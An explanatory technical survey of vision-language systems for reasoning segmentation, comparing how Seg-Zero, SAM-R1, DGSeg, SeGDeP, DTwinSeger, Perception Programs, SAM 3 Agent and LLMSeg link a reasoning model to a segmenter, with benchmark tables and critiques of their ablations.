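Liu and colleagues trained on 9,000 examples from RefCOCOg, a dataset of photographs with direct descriptions of objects. They computed the true boxes and points from its masks and supplied no examples of reasoning. The table gives the 3B model's test gIoU on RefCOCOg, the familiar domain, and ReasonSeg, the unfamiliar one.

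| Training | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 47.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 44.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 73.6 | 53.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning barely improved results on RefCOCOg and worsened them on ReasonSeg. It also damaged the VLM's ability to answer general questions about images, which reinforcement learning preserved. Seg-Zero describes its system as "reasoning-chain guided", but written reasoning accounted for less than half of the gain from reinforcement learning on ReasonSeg. Reinforcement learning added 3.7 points without written reasoning and another 2.5 with it. On RefCOCOg, which requires little reasoning, written reasoning added only 0.4 points. Removing the two points from SAM's prompt lowered the ReasonSeg score by 0.2, whereas removing the box lowered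 it by 8.3.

With a stricter format reward and more samples per question, Seg-Zero's 3B version reached 56.1 on the ReasonSeg test set and its 7B version reached 57.5. In the same comparison, a newer LISA-7B scored 48.7 and Grounded SAM, which has no reasoning model, scored 21.3. Seg-Zero also has a newer VLM and segmenter than LISA, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the link. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SAM 2 scored 47.6 before any Seg-Zero training, almost the same as the larger LISA.

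A frozen segmenter can also score lower because its masks are more precise than the annotations. Liu and colleagues checked 100 masks from the RefCOCO family of datasets and found carelessly drawn edges in almost 70% of them. LISA's decoder trains on masks like these and can learn to reproduce their flaws, but Seg-Zero's SAM 2 can't because it is frozen.

### SAM-R1: rewarding the mask

Seg-Zero's reward doesn't depend on the mask, so the VLM can learn to write boxes that score well without learning which boxes produce good masks from SAM 2. *SAM-R1* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) runs SAM 2 on every sampled answer during training and bases the reward on the mask's IoU. An IoU above 0.8 earns 4 points, above 0.7 earns 3, above 0.5 earns 2, and anything lower earns nothing. The oversized box around the mug would get all 4 points if SAM 2 still outlined the mug well, and none if the mask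 covered mostly desk.

SAM 2 stays frozen in this framework and passes no gradient to the VLM, which learns only from one reward per answer. Huang and colleagues still call the framework "end-to-end", and they name joint training of the two models as a next step.

SAM-R1 scored 60.2 gIoU on the ReasonSeg test set, compared with 58.3 for Seg-Zero-7B. The Seg-Zero figure comes from a rerun with its released weights. Huang and colleagues report that Seg-Zero's published scores "used different weights per metric" and that they could not reproduce them. The largest drop was in validation cIoU, from a published 62.0 to 52.0 in the rerun. Test gIoU was slightly higher than the published 57.5, so the rerun does not weaken Seg-Zero's main result.

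Huang and colleagues attribute their improvement mainly to the mask reward, but their ablation doesn't quite support this. They also modified GRPO to allow larger updates towards high-scoring answers and to weight every token equally in the loss. With ordinary GRPO, SAM-R1 scored 57.8, just below the rerun of Seg-Zero. The mask reward may still have made training more efficient, since SAM-R1 used 3,000 examples and Seg-Zero used 9,000. On RefCOCOg the two systems were nearly equal, at 73.1 and 73.3 cIoU.

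### When the box is slightly off

A nearly correct box can still lead to a bad mask. Moving any box by 10% of its width and 10% of its height reduces its IoU with the original to 0.81 / 1.19 = 0.68, which comfortably passes Seg-Zero's IoU test. If two people stand close together, the moved box may fit the second person about as well as the first. If the target is thin, such as a ski, the moved box may cut off part of it.

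Seg-Zero's figures suggest that much accuracy is lost at this stage. On the ReasonSeg test set, 86.6% of the 7B model's boxes had an IoU above 0.5, but the masks had an average IoU of 57.5%. Even if every failed box had led to a mask with an IoU of zero, the masks from successful boxes would average only 66%. This assumes that the same weights produced both figures. *Revisit to Segment* includes two examples, a barbell and some glass windows, in which the VLM described and located the target plausibly but SAM 2 returned masks with IoUs of 39.8% and 19.1%. It warns that such cases don't prove the mask decoder is at fault.

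*DGSeg* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a dog's nose. The VLM identifies the nose correctly but draws a loose box that includes much of the dog, so the segmenter outlines the dog. The text prompt "nose" would exclude the rest of the animal. SAM 3 accepts text and boxes together, but it normally combines them into one prompt, so an error in either can spoil the whole mask.

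DGSeg instead runs SAM 3's segmentation stage once with the text and once with the box. Each run gives every pixel a score, positive if the pixel seems to belong to the target. A small network, the gate, then looks at the features from both runs and chooses a weight W between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

final score = W · (text score) + (1 − W) · (box score).

Suppose a pixel on the dog's cheek scores −2 with the text prompt and +1 with the box prompt. If W, the weight on the text score, is 0.7, the final score is −1.4 + 0.3 = −1.1, and the pixel stays out of the mask. The gate learns from examples with known masks, where the two runs can be compared for accuracy.

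With the 3B model, giving SAM 3 both prompts at once scored 55.7 gIoU on the ReasonSeg test set, hardly better than the box alone at 54.9. The gate raised the score to 60.0. A plain average of the two separate runs scored 58.2, so more than half of the improvement came from keeping the prompts apart. The extra run reduced speed by only 2%, since the VLM does most of the computation.

The 7B version reached 67.3, compared with 62.6 for SAM 3 Agent using the same VLM. (Zeng and colleagues' comparison lists SAM-R1's validation gIoU as 54.0, but Huang and colleagues report 64.0.) The gate can't catch a misread request, because both prompts come from the same VLM. If the VLM wrongly decides that the request is about the dog's collar, the text and the box will agree on the collar.

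### SeGDeP: separating "what" from "where"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the link in *SeGDeP*, also known as SCoSeg, so that a failure to understand the request, such as choosing the collar, can be told apart from a failure to locate the target, such as drawing a loose box around the nose. Qwen3-VL-4B reasons through a series of short questions and answers, then writes a label and a box. Two separate networks take the model's hidden vectors from this stage. One produces 32 vectors that represent what the target is, in the format of SAM 3's text prompts. The other produces a box for where the target is, then adjusts the edges using image features from inside that box. SAM 3's decoder receives the 32 vectors and the adjusted box.

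Gradients from the mask can reach both networks, as in LISA, and a person can still look at the box, as in Seg-Zero. The design also allows a fairly direct comparison between hidden vectors and written prompts. SAM 3 scored 61.7 gIoU on the ReasonSeg validation set when Zhao and colleagues gave it the VLM's written label and box directly, and 66.0 with the learned prompts. The comparison somewhat favours the learned prompts, because training rewarded the adjusted box and not the written one. The written box alone scored 62.3, so adding the written label lowered the score slightly, which is consistent with DGSeg's argument about combined prompts.

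Zhao and colleagues tested the separation by building a version in which "what" and "where" share one connecting network. It scored 64.3, compared with 66.0 for the separate design. The gap was larger before reinforcement learning (53.1 against 56.4). These differences are modest on 200 images, although the scores are averages over three runs. SeGDeP's test score was 59.6, but its training included ReasonSeg examples, which Seg-Zero, SAM-R1 and DGSeg did not use.

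Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to conflict between the two tasks. In the shared version, the gradients for "what" and "where" pointed in opposing directions for 37% to 46% of samples. But two unrelated directions would oppose each other about half the time, and the average cosine between these gradients was close to zero. The tasks seem to have little effect on each other, so the ablation is better evidence for separation than the gradients are.

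The separate channels can also be changed independently. In images with several objects of the same kind, Zhao and colleagues replaced the "what" input with that of a similar object and kept the original "where" input. For about 91% of pairs, the objects' boxes overlapped little (IoU below 0.3) and mask cIoU fell by less than two points, so location almost entirely determined the mask. When the boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5, cIoU fell by about 20 points or more, which suggests that identity matters most when a box can't distinguish the candidates.

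In another test on these images, they supplied the true box. Mask cIoU rose from 84.3 to 89.1 on RefCOCO and from 82.4 to 89.4 on RefCOCO+, whose descriptions avoid words for absolute position. Better localisation accounts for only part of this improvement, since the true box also corrects cases where the VLM had picked the wrong object.

For a single image, the easiest first check is to read the label. When asked what tennis players use to hit the ball, SeGDeP output the label "tennis racket held in the player's hand" and a box around the racket. If the label had named the ball, the VLM would have misunderstood the request. If the label had named the racket but the box had surrounded the ball, the VLM would have understood the request but failed to locate the target. This check isn't conclusive, because SAM 3 receives the 32 vectors rather than the label, and the two may not match.

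## Reasoning from a written description of the picture, in DTwinSeger and Perception Programs

In LISA, Seg-Zero and their successors, a VLM identifies what the request refers to in the image and then prompts SAM. DTwinSeger runs SAM first to outline whatever it can find. A VLM then labels the outlines, and a language model picks the target from a written list without receiving the image. ViperGPT's language model didn't receive the image either, but the program it wrote could still query the pixels. DTwinSeger's language model cannot recover visual facts missing from the list.

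### From 1,024 points to a list of objects

In *Decoupling the Image Perception and Multimodal Reasoning for Reasoning Segmentation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) call this list a "digital twin" of the image. To build it, GPT-4o first uses the query and the image to classify the target as a group of objects, a single object or part of an object. SAM then takes a 32-by-32 grid of points as prompts and returns a mask for each of the 1,024 points. DTwinSeger discards the masks that SAM scores as low quality.

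The next step depends on the kind of target. For a part, such as the handle of a mug, DTwinSeger only removes near-duplicates, which it recognises by their high IoU with another mask. For whole objects and groups, it prompts SAM again at the centre of each mask, finds the largest mask m* and computes for every other mask m

R = |m ∩ m*| / |m|,

the share of m that lies inside m*. If R is above a threshold, m goes. IoU would not work here. A logo of 300 pixels on a mug of 4,000 has an IoU of only 0.075 with the mug, but its R is 1.

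All this takes about 6.5 seconds per image on a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. GPT-4o then labels each remaining mask, using the query, the cropped object and, for context, the other masks. Ordinary code adds each object's box, area and position relative to the other objects, and writes everything as JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

For the desk from earlier sections, in an image of 1,000 by 800 pixels, the result might be:

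```json
{
  "1": {"spatial": "box (400, 200, 800, 500), 14% of image, right of 2, above 3",
        "semantic": "open laptop"},
  "2": {"spatial": "box (320, 320, 380, 400), 0.5% of image, left of 1",
        "semantic": "red mug"},
  "3": {"spatial": "box (570, 530, 630, 610), 0.5% of image, below 1",
        "semantic": "blue mug"}
}
```

Suppose the query is "the drink at risk if somebody pushes the laptop to the left". The laptop spans heights 200 to 500. Object 2 is to its left at heights 320 to 400, so it is in the way. Object 3 starts at 530, below the laptop's lower edge. The language model returns the number 2, and DTwinSeger outputs that object's stored mask. The text is enough here unless the red mug is some distance behind the laptop, which can't be determined from the boxes.

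If the query were "the drink that has gone cold", nothing in the list above would help. But GPT-4o has the query when it writes the labels, so it might have written "red mug, no steam rising" instead. That would leave the language model little reasoning to do, because GPT-4o would already have inferred that steam matters and checked for it.

### How much reasoning happens during labelling

The table gives gIoU on ReasonSeg for DTwinSeger and LISA++, a later version of LISA.

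| System | Validation | Test | Test, short queries | Test, long queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA++ | 64.2 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 59.3 |
| DTwinSeger, no fine-tuning | 65.4 | 64.4 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| DTwinSeger, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |

Without fine-tuning, DTwinSeger leads by only 1.2 points on the validation set, and the lead depends on GPT-4o. It scores 63.7 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 60.1 with GPT-4o-mini, both below LISA++. Its lead on the larger test set is more convincing.

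The fine-tuned version uses Llama-3.3-70B as the reasoner. Li and colleagues had experts annotate 239 examples as a series of progressively shorter object lists, with a reason for keeping or dropping each object. They name GPT-4o as the reasoner for use without fine-tuning, so the 7.7-point gain on validation may come partly from the change of model.

DTwinSeger's ablations suggest that its accuracy depends heavily on labelling. Validation gIoU was 65.4 when the prompt told GPT-4o to summarise its observations before choosing the best label, 50.6 when it only asked GPT-4o for a description, and 27.6 when OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, supplied the labels instead. But none of these tests hides the query from GPT-4o, so they can't separate the effect of better recognition and fuller descriptions from that of reasoning about the query.

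*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an older system, offers a more direct comparison on a different task. It had a VLM describe an image and a language model answer from the description. GPT-4o described the images and GPT-3.5 answered questions from MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image. Accuracy was 48.4% when GPT-4o was given a general instruction to describe the picture, and 54.5% when the instruction also listed what to look for, which GPT-3.5 had worked out from the question. The largest gain, 10 points, was on fine-grained perception, where a general description is most likely to omit the relevant detail.

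Qiao and colleagues also used GPT-4o both to describe the image and to answer from the description. It scored 61%, which includes random guesses for questions the language model declined to answer, and 61.6% when answering directly from the image. A good, question-specific description therefore worked almost as well as the image on these questions, but no better. Most small VLMs did better when GPT-3.5 did the reasoning, while the strongest ones tended to do worse.

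Later systems differ in how strictly they separate perception from reasoning. The VLM in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) may report only simple visual facts. If a question needs several steps, outside knowledge or interpretation, the VLM must reply "I cannot answer this question", and the language model has to ask a simpler one. In some settings of *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025), the language model receives the VLM's attempted solution along with a caption. Both systems use a text-only language model as the reasoner, but only the first leaves most of the reasoning to it.

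### What the text leaves out

*MIRL* (2026) borrows an inequality from information theory to describe this bottleneck. Let I be the image, q the question, D the description and a the answer. Then

I(a; I | q) ≤ I(D; I | q),

where I(x; y | q) measures how much x reveals about y once the question is known. In words, the answer can't contain more information about the image than the description does. In *MIRL* this is an analogy, because the same VLM writes the description and continues to reason with the image available. For DTwinSeger's language model it holds exactly, as the description is its only source of information about the image. The loss is harmless if the question doesn't need what is missing.

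A written description easily loses texture and fine distinctions, because the describer has to put them into words. *RAVEN* (2026), which presents a navigation system with a visual memory, gives the example of a captioner that reduces chicken thighs to "meat in a refrigerator", so a later search for chicken thighs can miss the picture. "Red mug" omits the glaze, a hairline crack and the shape of the handle, any of which might identify the mug somebody wants.

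Whole objects can go missing too. On the 1,000-by-800 image, SAM's grid points are about 31 pixels apart horizontally and 25 vertically, so a pen cap 15 pixels wide can fall between them. The filtering can also delete a real object's mask if it lies inside a larger one.

Relations may be the hardest thing to transcribe, since one mistake can change an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, tested this on flowcharts, with questions such as which boxes lead directly into a given box. Qwen3.5-122B answered 87% of questions correctly from text taken from the chart's source file, 27% to 29% from the image, and 23% from text it had extracted from the image without knowing the question. The source text includes some relation labels that aren't printed in the image, which gives it an unfair advantage, but on questions about incoming arrows alone, the gap was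 still 86% to 25%.

Badly formatted text doesn't explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues retried the failed extractions, nearly all became valid, but accuracy rose by less than a point. In a separate experiment, they changed one arrow in the source text. The model then gave the original answer 0% to 3.5% of the time when the question depended on that arrow, and 92% to 94% of the time when it didn't. A description can therefore score well on overall accuracy and still contain the one error that changes the answer.

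A system can keep some of the lost geometry outside the text. *Constructing and Interpreting Digital Twin Representations for Visual Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Unberath, 2025) trains a language model to decide which vision models to run and then reason over the resulting JSON. The JSON includes each object's average depth and a file path to the masks. The language model can write Python code that opens the masks and measures them, so it can find an exact boundary without reading thousands of pixel coordinates. On the hardest level of a video segmentation benchmark, average region overlap was 0.785, compared with 0.747 for an earlier untrained system with the same kind of representation.

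### Asking again, or returning to the pixels

The reasoner can query a vision-language model (VLM) for details missing from a description. *Mitigating Visual Context Degradation in Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this without a segmenter. Qwen3-32B, a language model without access to the image, first requests a general description from the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If it has enough information, it answers. Otherwise, it generates more specific questions, in at most two rounds of up to three questions each. In one example, the VLM first counts 15 kangaroos, then corrects this to 14 after further questions.

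On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the pair scored 46.6% and the VLM alone 25.4%. This mostly shows the value of adding a much larger model that is good at mathematics. When Jia and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning, the score fell to 36.8%, and the pair did slightly worse than the VLM alone on two other benchmarks, LogicVista and WeMath. More rounds of dialogue didn't reliably help. MathVision accuracy was 41.7% with one round, peaked with two and fell to 42.9% with four.

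*SPARC* (Avogaro, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the image itself for reasoning. It prompts the same VLM twice, first for only the coordinates of regions relevant to the question. It then supplies the image again, with crops of those regions, and prompts for the answer. The crops preserve texture and other details that a description might omit.

Coordinates take few tokens to write, so SPARC can sample the first step eight times with little compute. It averages boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and keeps the others as separate crops. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks of high-resolution images.

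| Model | Alone | SPARC | SPARC with eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.6 | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.0 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

Splitting the prompt in two added little by itself. The better result for the 4B model came from searching more thoroughly for the right region. Avogaro and colleagues report much larger gains when they shrink the images to 256 pixels, but they take the crops from the full-size originals, which gives SPARC detail that the baseline lacks.

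The split also allows region selection to be trained separately from answering. A small set of added weights, active only while the VLM chooses regions, raised the 4B model's score from 74.8 to 76.8 without changing the weights it uses to answer.

### Perception Programs: tool outputs as text

A reasoning model can also keep the image while text replaces only a tool's visual output. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, April 2026) does this with Perception Programs, which are structured summaries, not programs that run. Each entry in a summary contains an identifier, a location on a scale of 0 to 1,000, a reading from the tool and sometimes a label. A summary can also list relations between entries.

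For a depth map, ordinary code divides the image into a grid and records the lowest and highest value in each cell, where higher means nearer to the camera. It then compares the average depths of neighbouring cells. If cell a has average μₐ and cell b has average μ_b, the code writes "a in front of b" when

μₐ > μ_b + τ,

where τ is a small margin that prevents trivial differences from counting. On a 10-by-10 grid over the desk, the red mug falls in cell 44 and the laptop's left edge in cell 45. Their entries might be:

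```yaml
- {id: 44, location: [350, 450], depth: [0.48, 0.74]}
- {id: 45, location: [450, 450], depth: [0.50, 0.60]}
relations:
- [44, in-front-of, 45]
```

This supplies the depth that the boxes lacked. The depth is still coarse, because the range for cell 44 includes both the mug and whatever is behind it.

Janjua and colleagues tested five VLMs on six visual tasks: five from BLINK, plus a harder version of BLINK's depth task. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks. In the middle column, the models also received the tool's output as an image, such as a coloured depth map. In the last column, they received the text version instead.

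| Model | Original images only | Plus tool's image | Plus text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 60 | 61 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 67 | 81 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 56 | 57 | 82 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 43 | 45 | 54 |

Showing models the tool's image made almost no difference on average and sometimes lowered their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 48% to 34% on judging which way a camera had moved. The text version helped every model, though the smallest gained only three points on depth.

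Janjua and colleagues attribute the improvement to the format, and one of their experiments supports this well. They asked GPT-5 Mini to read a depth map and write the summary itself. It ordered the cells from near to far roughly correctly on a 3-by-3 grid, but almost randomly on finer grids. Its accuracy on the hardest depth questions stayed near 50% on every grid when it used its own summaries, but rose as the grid became finer when it used correct ones. So GPT-5 Mini could use the depth information but could not extract it from the picture.

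The comparison in the table is less controlled, because the text often contains more information than the tool's image. BLINK marks the candidate points on its pictures, and the text version also gives their coordinates. On one task, matching a point between two photographs, choosing the candidate with the nearest coordinates is right 85% of the time, without using either photograph. GPT-5 Mini scored 77% from the photographs and 94% with the text, so the coordinates alone could account for much of that gain.

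In the jigsaw task, the text gives a numerical score for how well each piece fits, while the tool's image shows the two completed pictures. With the text, the VLM only has to pick the higher score. Switching from the image to the text therefore also moves the comparison into the tool, though that may be a sensible division of labour. Janjua and colleagues also chose tasks for which a suitable tool exists.

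### Text against images at equal training

*Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) is a stricter test of using text as the only link between perception and reasoning. The questions, such as how many pedestrians there are or how far away the nearest one is, are about photographs from a campus robot. Detectors and distance estimators produce a list of objects, ordinary code turns the list into text, and an unmodified language model answers from that text. With 7B models, this text-only system scored 78.9%, compared with 74.6% for a VLM that received the image. With 3B models, the scores were 76.7% and 69.1%.

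The code's advance computations turned out to matter more than the use of text. The distance questions offered three answers, "under 5 m", "5 to 15 m" and "over 15 m". In an earlier version, the language model could be given "4.2 m" and still choose the wrong one. In more than half of the errors on these questions, the detected distances implied the right answer. The code in the final version therefore writes "under 5 m" itself. A plain object list without such phrases scored 14 points lower.

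This only works when the designer knows what people will ask. On new kinds of questions, such as how many objects lie within a given radius, the 7B system led by about four points and the 3B system had no clear lead. DTwinSeger avoids this problem by showing the labelling VLM the query, but this separates perception from reasoning less completely.

The original comparison also favoured the text system, because its detectors had been trained on recordings from the same campus and it used two cameras where the VLM used one. Xu and Sankar then fine-tuned a 3B VLM and a 3B text-only model on the same 16,000 questions. The VLM scored 84.4% and the text-only model 84.0%, a difference too small to show that either was better. A 3B language model without fine-tuning scored 92.5% when given a perfect object list, so better detection would probably help the text system more than further training of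 its reasoner.

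## Repeated search and checking, in SAM 3 Agent

In SAM 3 Agent, which Meta published with the SAM 3 segmenter in November 2025, a VLM sends SAM 3 a short phrase, examines the returned masks, and either selects from them or tries another phrase. Seg-Zero's VLM writes its coordinates only once, and DTwinSeger's language model picks only once from a fixed list, so neither system can try again if the box is loose or the list omits the object.

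### SAM 3: one phrase, every matching object

SAM and SAM 2 outline one object for each prompt. SAM 3 can take a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and return a separate mask for every object that matches it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) defines the phrase as a noun with at most one or two attributes. "The mug nearest the laptop" does not fit this definition because it depends on a relation between objects.

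SAM 3's detector starts from 200 candidates. Each one has to establish where an object's edges are, which depends on a small part of the picture, and whether the object is a mug, which may depend on all of it. Carion and colleagues argue that these two jobs interfere with each other. They therefore added a "presence token", which estimates from the whole image whether the concept appears anywhere. Each candidate then only has to estimate how well it matches if the concept does appear:

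score of candidate i = P(concept appears) · P(candidate i matches | concept appears).

Suppose the phrase is "mug" and the presence probability for the desk photograph is 0.95. A mug with a match probability of 0.90 scores 0.86, and a pen pot with 0.40 scores 0.38. At a threshold of 0.5, which Meta uses in its main tests, SAM 3 returns the mug and drops the pen pot. Now suppose the phrase is "wine glass" and the presence probability is 0.20. If the mug looks enough like a glass to get a match probability of 0.70, it scores only 0.14. All candidates share the presence probability, so SAM 3 returns nothing whenever it is below 0.5.

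The presence token helps modestly. Meta's main metric, cgF1, multiplies a score for the masks (on images where the object is present) by a score for judging whether it is present. In an ablation, the token raised cgF1 from 50.7 to 52.2, improving judgements of presence but slightly worsening the masks. Training with 30 "hard negatives" per image, phrases for things that could plausibly be in the picture but aren't, raised cgF1 far more, from 28.3 to 43.0.

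On SA-Co/Gold, a benchmark in which three people annotated every phrase, SAM 3 scored 54.1 cgF1, about 74% of estimated human performance (72.8) and more than twice the score of the best earlier system. Carion and colleagues also tested whether language models could check SAM 3's work. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on human verdicts, then used one version in place of the presence score and another to reject bad masks. This raised cgF1 from 54.0 to 62.3, closing a little under half of the gap to humans without changing the segmenter, which is good evidence that checking is worthwhile. SAM 3 Agent also uses a model to check SAM 3's output, but its VLM has no special training for that task.

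SAM 3 cannot handle indirect requests by itself. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) gave it the full ReasonSeg queries as prompts, and it scored 11.3 cIoU on the test set. It scored 63.2 when a VLM, Gemini 3.7 Flash, directed it as an agent. SAM 3 also performs poorly on specialised vocabulary, including aircraft types and medical terms. MedSAM3 addresses the medical terms.

### Numbers drawn on the picture

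When SAM 3 returns four masks, the VLM needs a way to specify one of them. SAM 3 Agent uses Set-of-Mark prompting, a technique that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and ordinary code draws a number on each. The VLM receives the marked image and can output "region 3". The code has stored the mask for each number, so this output identifies an exact set of pixels without the VLM having to write coordinates.

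Each number has to be placed so that it is clear which region it labels. If a mug stands in front of a laptop, the centre of the laptop's region may fall on or beside the mug, and a "1" drawn there could seem to label the mug. Yang and colleagues number the smallest regions first and exclude them when numbering larger ones. They place each number at the point furthest from any edge of the remaining area, or just outside the region if the number would cover it.

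Of the VLMs Yang and colleagues tried in 2023, only GPT-4V could use the marks well. GPT-4V had no API, so they submitted the images by hand through ChatGPT, and most of their tests covered only 100 images each. Unlike text, marks and coloured masks drawn on the picture can also hide the details the VLM needs to compare.

### Four tools and a short memory

The agent's VLM acts only through tool calls. Carion and colleagues gave it four tools.

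| Tool | What the VLM supplies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `segment_phrase` | A simple noun phrase | SAM 3 outlines every match, and the system deletes all earlier masks |
| `examine_each_mask` | Nothing | The VLM views the masks one at a time and rejects the wrong ones |
| `select_masks_and_return` | One or more mask numbers | The system returns those masks and stops |
| `report_no_mask` | Nothing | The system reports that nothing fits the request and stops |

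After calling either of the first two tools, the VLM receives the picture with the current masks numbered in order of SAM 3's confidence, plus a sentence describing what changed. `examine_each_mask` is for small or overlapping masks, which are hard to tell apart when drawn together.

The agent may take up to 60 steps on a difficult request. Each step adds an image to the conversation, which soon strains the VLM's context limit and its ability to compare images. The system therefore keeps the original request and everything since the latest call to `segment_phrase`, and replaces the rest with a list of the phrases already tried. The list shows that "cup" didn't work, but not whether SAM 3 found nothing or found six wrong objects.

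Deleting the earlier masks also limits what the agent can return. If the request is for everything on the desk that could spill, "mug" might find the mugs and "vase" the vase, but the final answer can use only the masks from one phrase, so the VLM has to find a phrase that covers both. *Vision Harnessing Agent for Open Ad-hoc Segmentation* (2026) makes the more general criticism that the agent keeps searching for better prompts without accumulating visual progress. Its alternative, VASA, builds up the mask over several steps. VASA beat SAM 3 Agent by 13.5% to 25.3% on PARS, a test of ad-hoc concepts, but was on par with it on ReasonSeg, where most targets have common names.

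### Finding "the stronger Mario"

Carion and colleagues show one complete run, with Qwen2.5-VL 72B as the VLM. The input image is a banner on which pixel-art characters resembling Mario form an equation, and the request is for "the stronger Mario".

| Call | Phrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "stronger Mario" | No masks |
| 2 | "Mario" | No masks |
| 3 | "pixel character" | Four masks |
| 4 | None (selection) | The VLM returns mask 2 |

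The VLM worked out before its first call that the request probably meant the character on the right of the equation. It used the next two calls to search for words that SAM 3 could match to the picture, and they added nothing to that reasoning. A low presence probability for "Mario" would explain the empty results, though the trace doesn't include SAM 3's scores.

"Pixel character" works even though it is less specific than "stronger Mario" and fits all four figures, because the VLM can then choose the target from the numbered masks. SAM 3 Agent also returns empty results to the VLM, which can respond to them, whereas in ViperGPT a detector that found nothing could crash the program or lead to a wrong answer.

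### Changing the reasoner and keeping the segmenter

Carion and colleagues ran the agent with several VLMs, using the same version of SAM 3 and the same instructions for each. None of the runs involved training on reasoning segmentation. The table gives gIoU on the ReasonSeg test set, overall and for short and long queries.

| VLM | All | Short queries | Long queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.0 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
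| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 70.2 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70.8 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 73.7 | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.4 |

The segmenter is fixed, so the 11-point range comes from the VLMs. This range reflects some differences in perception as well as reasoning, because each VLM also has to look at the picture to propose phrases and choose masks. Model size explains only part of the range, since a newer 8B model nearly matched the older 72B one. The ranking also depends on the task. On OmniLabel, which tests finding objects from free-text descriptions, Llama 4 Maverick did worse than Qwen2.5-VL 7B (32.8 against 36.7 in average precision).

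Seg-Zero scored 57.5 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 5.5 points less than the agent with the same VLM. The gap can't be attributed to the loop alone, because Seg-Zero uses SAM 2 and the agent uses a newer segmenter that accepts text. The agent can also make several attempts and inspect the result. However, Seg-Zero's VLM was trained for the task, unlike the agent's.

A better-trained VLM can do as well without a loop. For *StAR*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both its box and the mask SAM 2 produced from that box. StAR makes one attempt, with the older SAM 2, and scored 67.5 on the ReasonSeg test set. In the same comparison, SAM 3 Agent scored 62.6 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. StAR scored 66.7 before its final round of training, which used 240 reasoning examples.

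With Qwen3-VL 8B, StAR and the agent scored almost the same on ReasonSeg, at 70.6 and 70.2. On ReasonSeg-X, a harder benchmark from the same team that includes comparisons between objects and multi-step problems, StAR scored 57.9 and the agent 42.3. The 240 reasoning examples came from ReasonSeg-X, which favours StAR, but even the earlier 7B version of StAR, without those examples, led the 7B agent by 47.4 to 34.4. Trying more phrases doesn't help much if the VLM has misunderstood the request.

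Yun and colleagues also tested a different way to use extra computation. They sampled 32 answers, grouped masks with an IoU above 0.85 and kept the group with the most votes. This raised the 7B score on ReasonSeg from 67.5 to 68.5. Unlike the agent's steps, these samples can run in parallel. Yun and colleagues also suggest using StAR to propose regions for an agent to verify.

### Outlines without a segmenter

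Hamdi's *LLMSeg* segments images without SAM 3. A general-purpose VLM draws a box around each target, then writes the control points of a closed curve around it, and code fills the curve in. The code then draws the resulting mask on the picture and sends the marked picture back to the VLM, which marks small areas to add or remove. This loop corrects the outline itself, whereas SAM 3 Agent can only try another phrase or choose among the masks it has.

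Hamdi ran both LLMSeg and SAM 3 Agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the comparison is unusually direct. On ReasonSeg, LLMSeg scored 71.5 cIoU on the validation set and 65.8 on the test set, while the agent scored 62.0 and 63.2. On a sample of 500 from RefCOCOg, whose descriptions are more direct, the agent led by 76.5 to 70.9. SAM 3 also draws more precise outlines, with an average precision for masks of 59.2 on COCO, compared with 50.5 for LLMSeg.

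The result depends heavily on the VLM. Hamdi tested 21 VLMs on the ReasonSeg validation set. Before any outline correction, gIoU ranged from 13.4 to 74.2, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. SAM 3 Agent scored 72.4 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, though it had reached 77.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Meta's own run. Good results on ReasonSeg therefore no longer require a separate segmenter, but one still helps where the exact edge matters. A separate segmenter may also need less computation, since LLMSeg can take up to 18 VLM calls per image, while SAM 3 processes a phrase in about 30 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

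### Where the agent trails

On RefCOCO's validation set, SAM 3 Agent scored 75.5 cIoU with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while X-SAM, which had trained on the task, scored 85.1. Carion and colleagues attribute the gap to annotation bias. All of RefCOCO's masks come from the older COCO dataset, and each description has exactly one correct object. A model trained on these examples can learn how COCO's annotators drew edges and which object they tended to mean, but an agent without that training can't. Carion and colleagues inspected the agent's worst results across the RefCOCO family and found that most were due to this kind of bias or to labelling errors.

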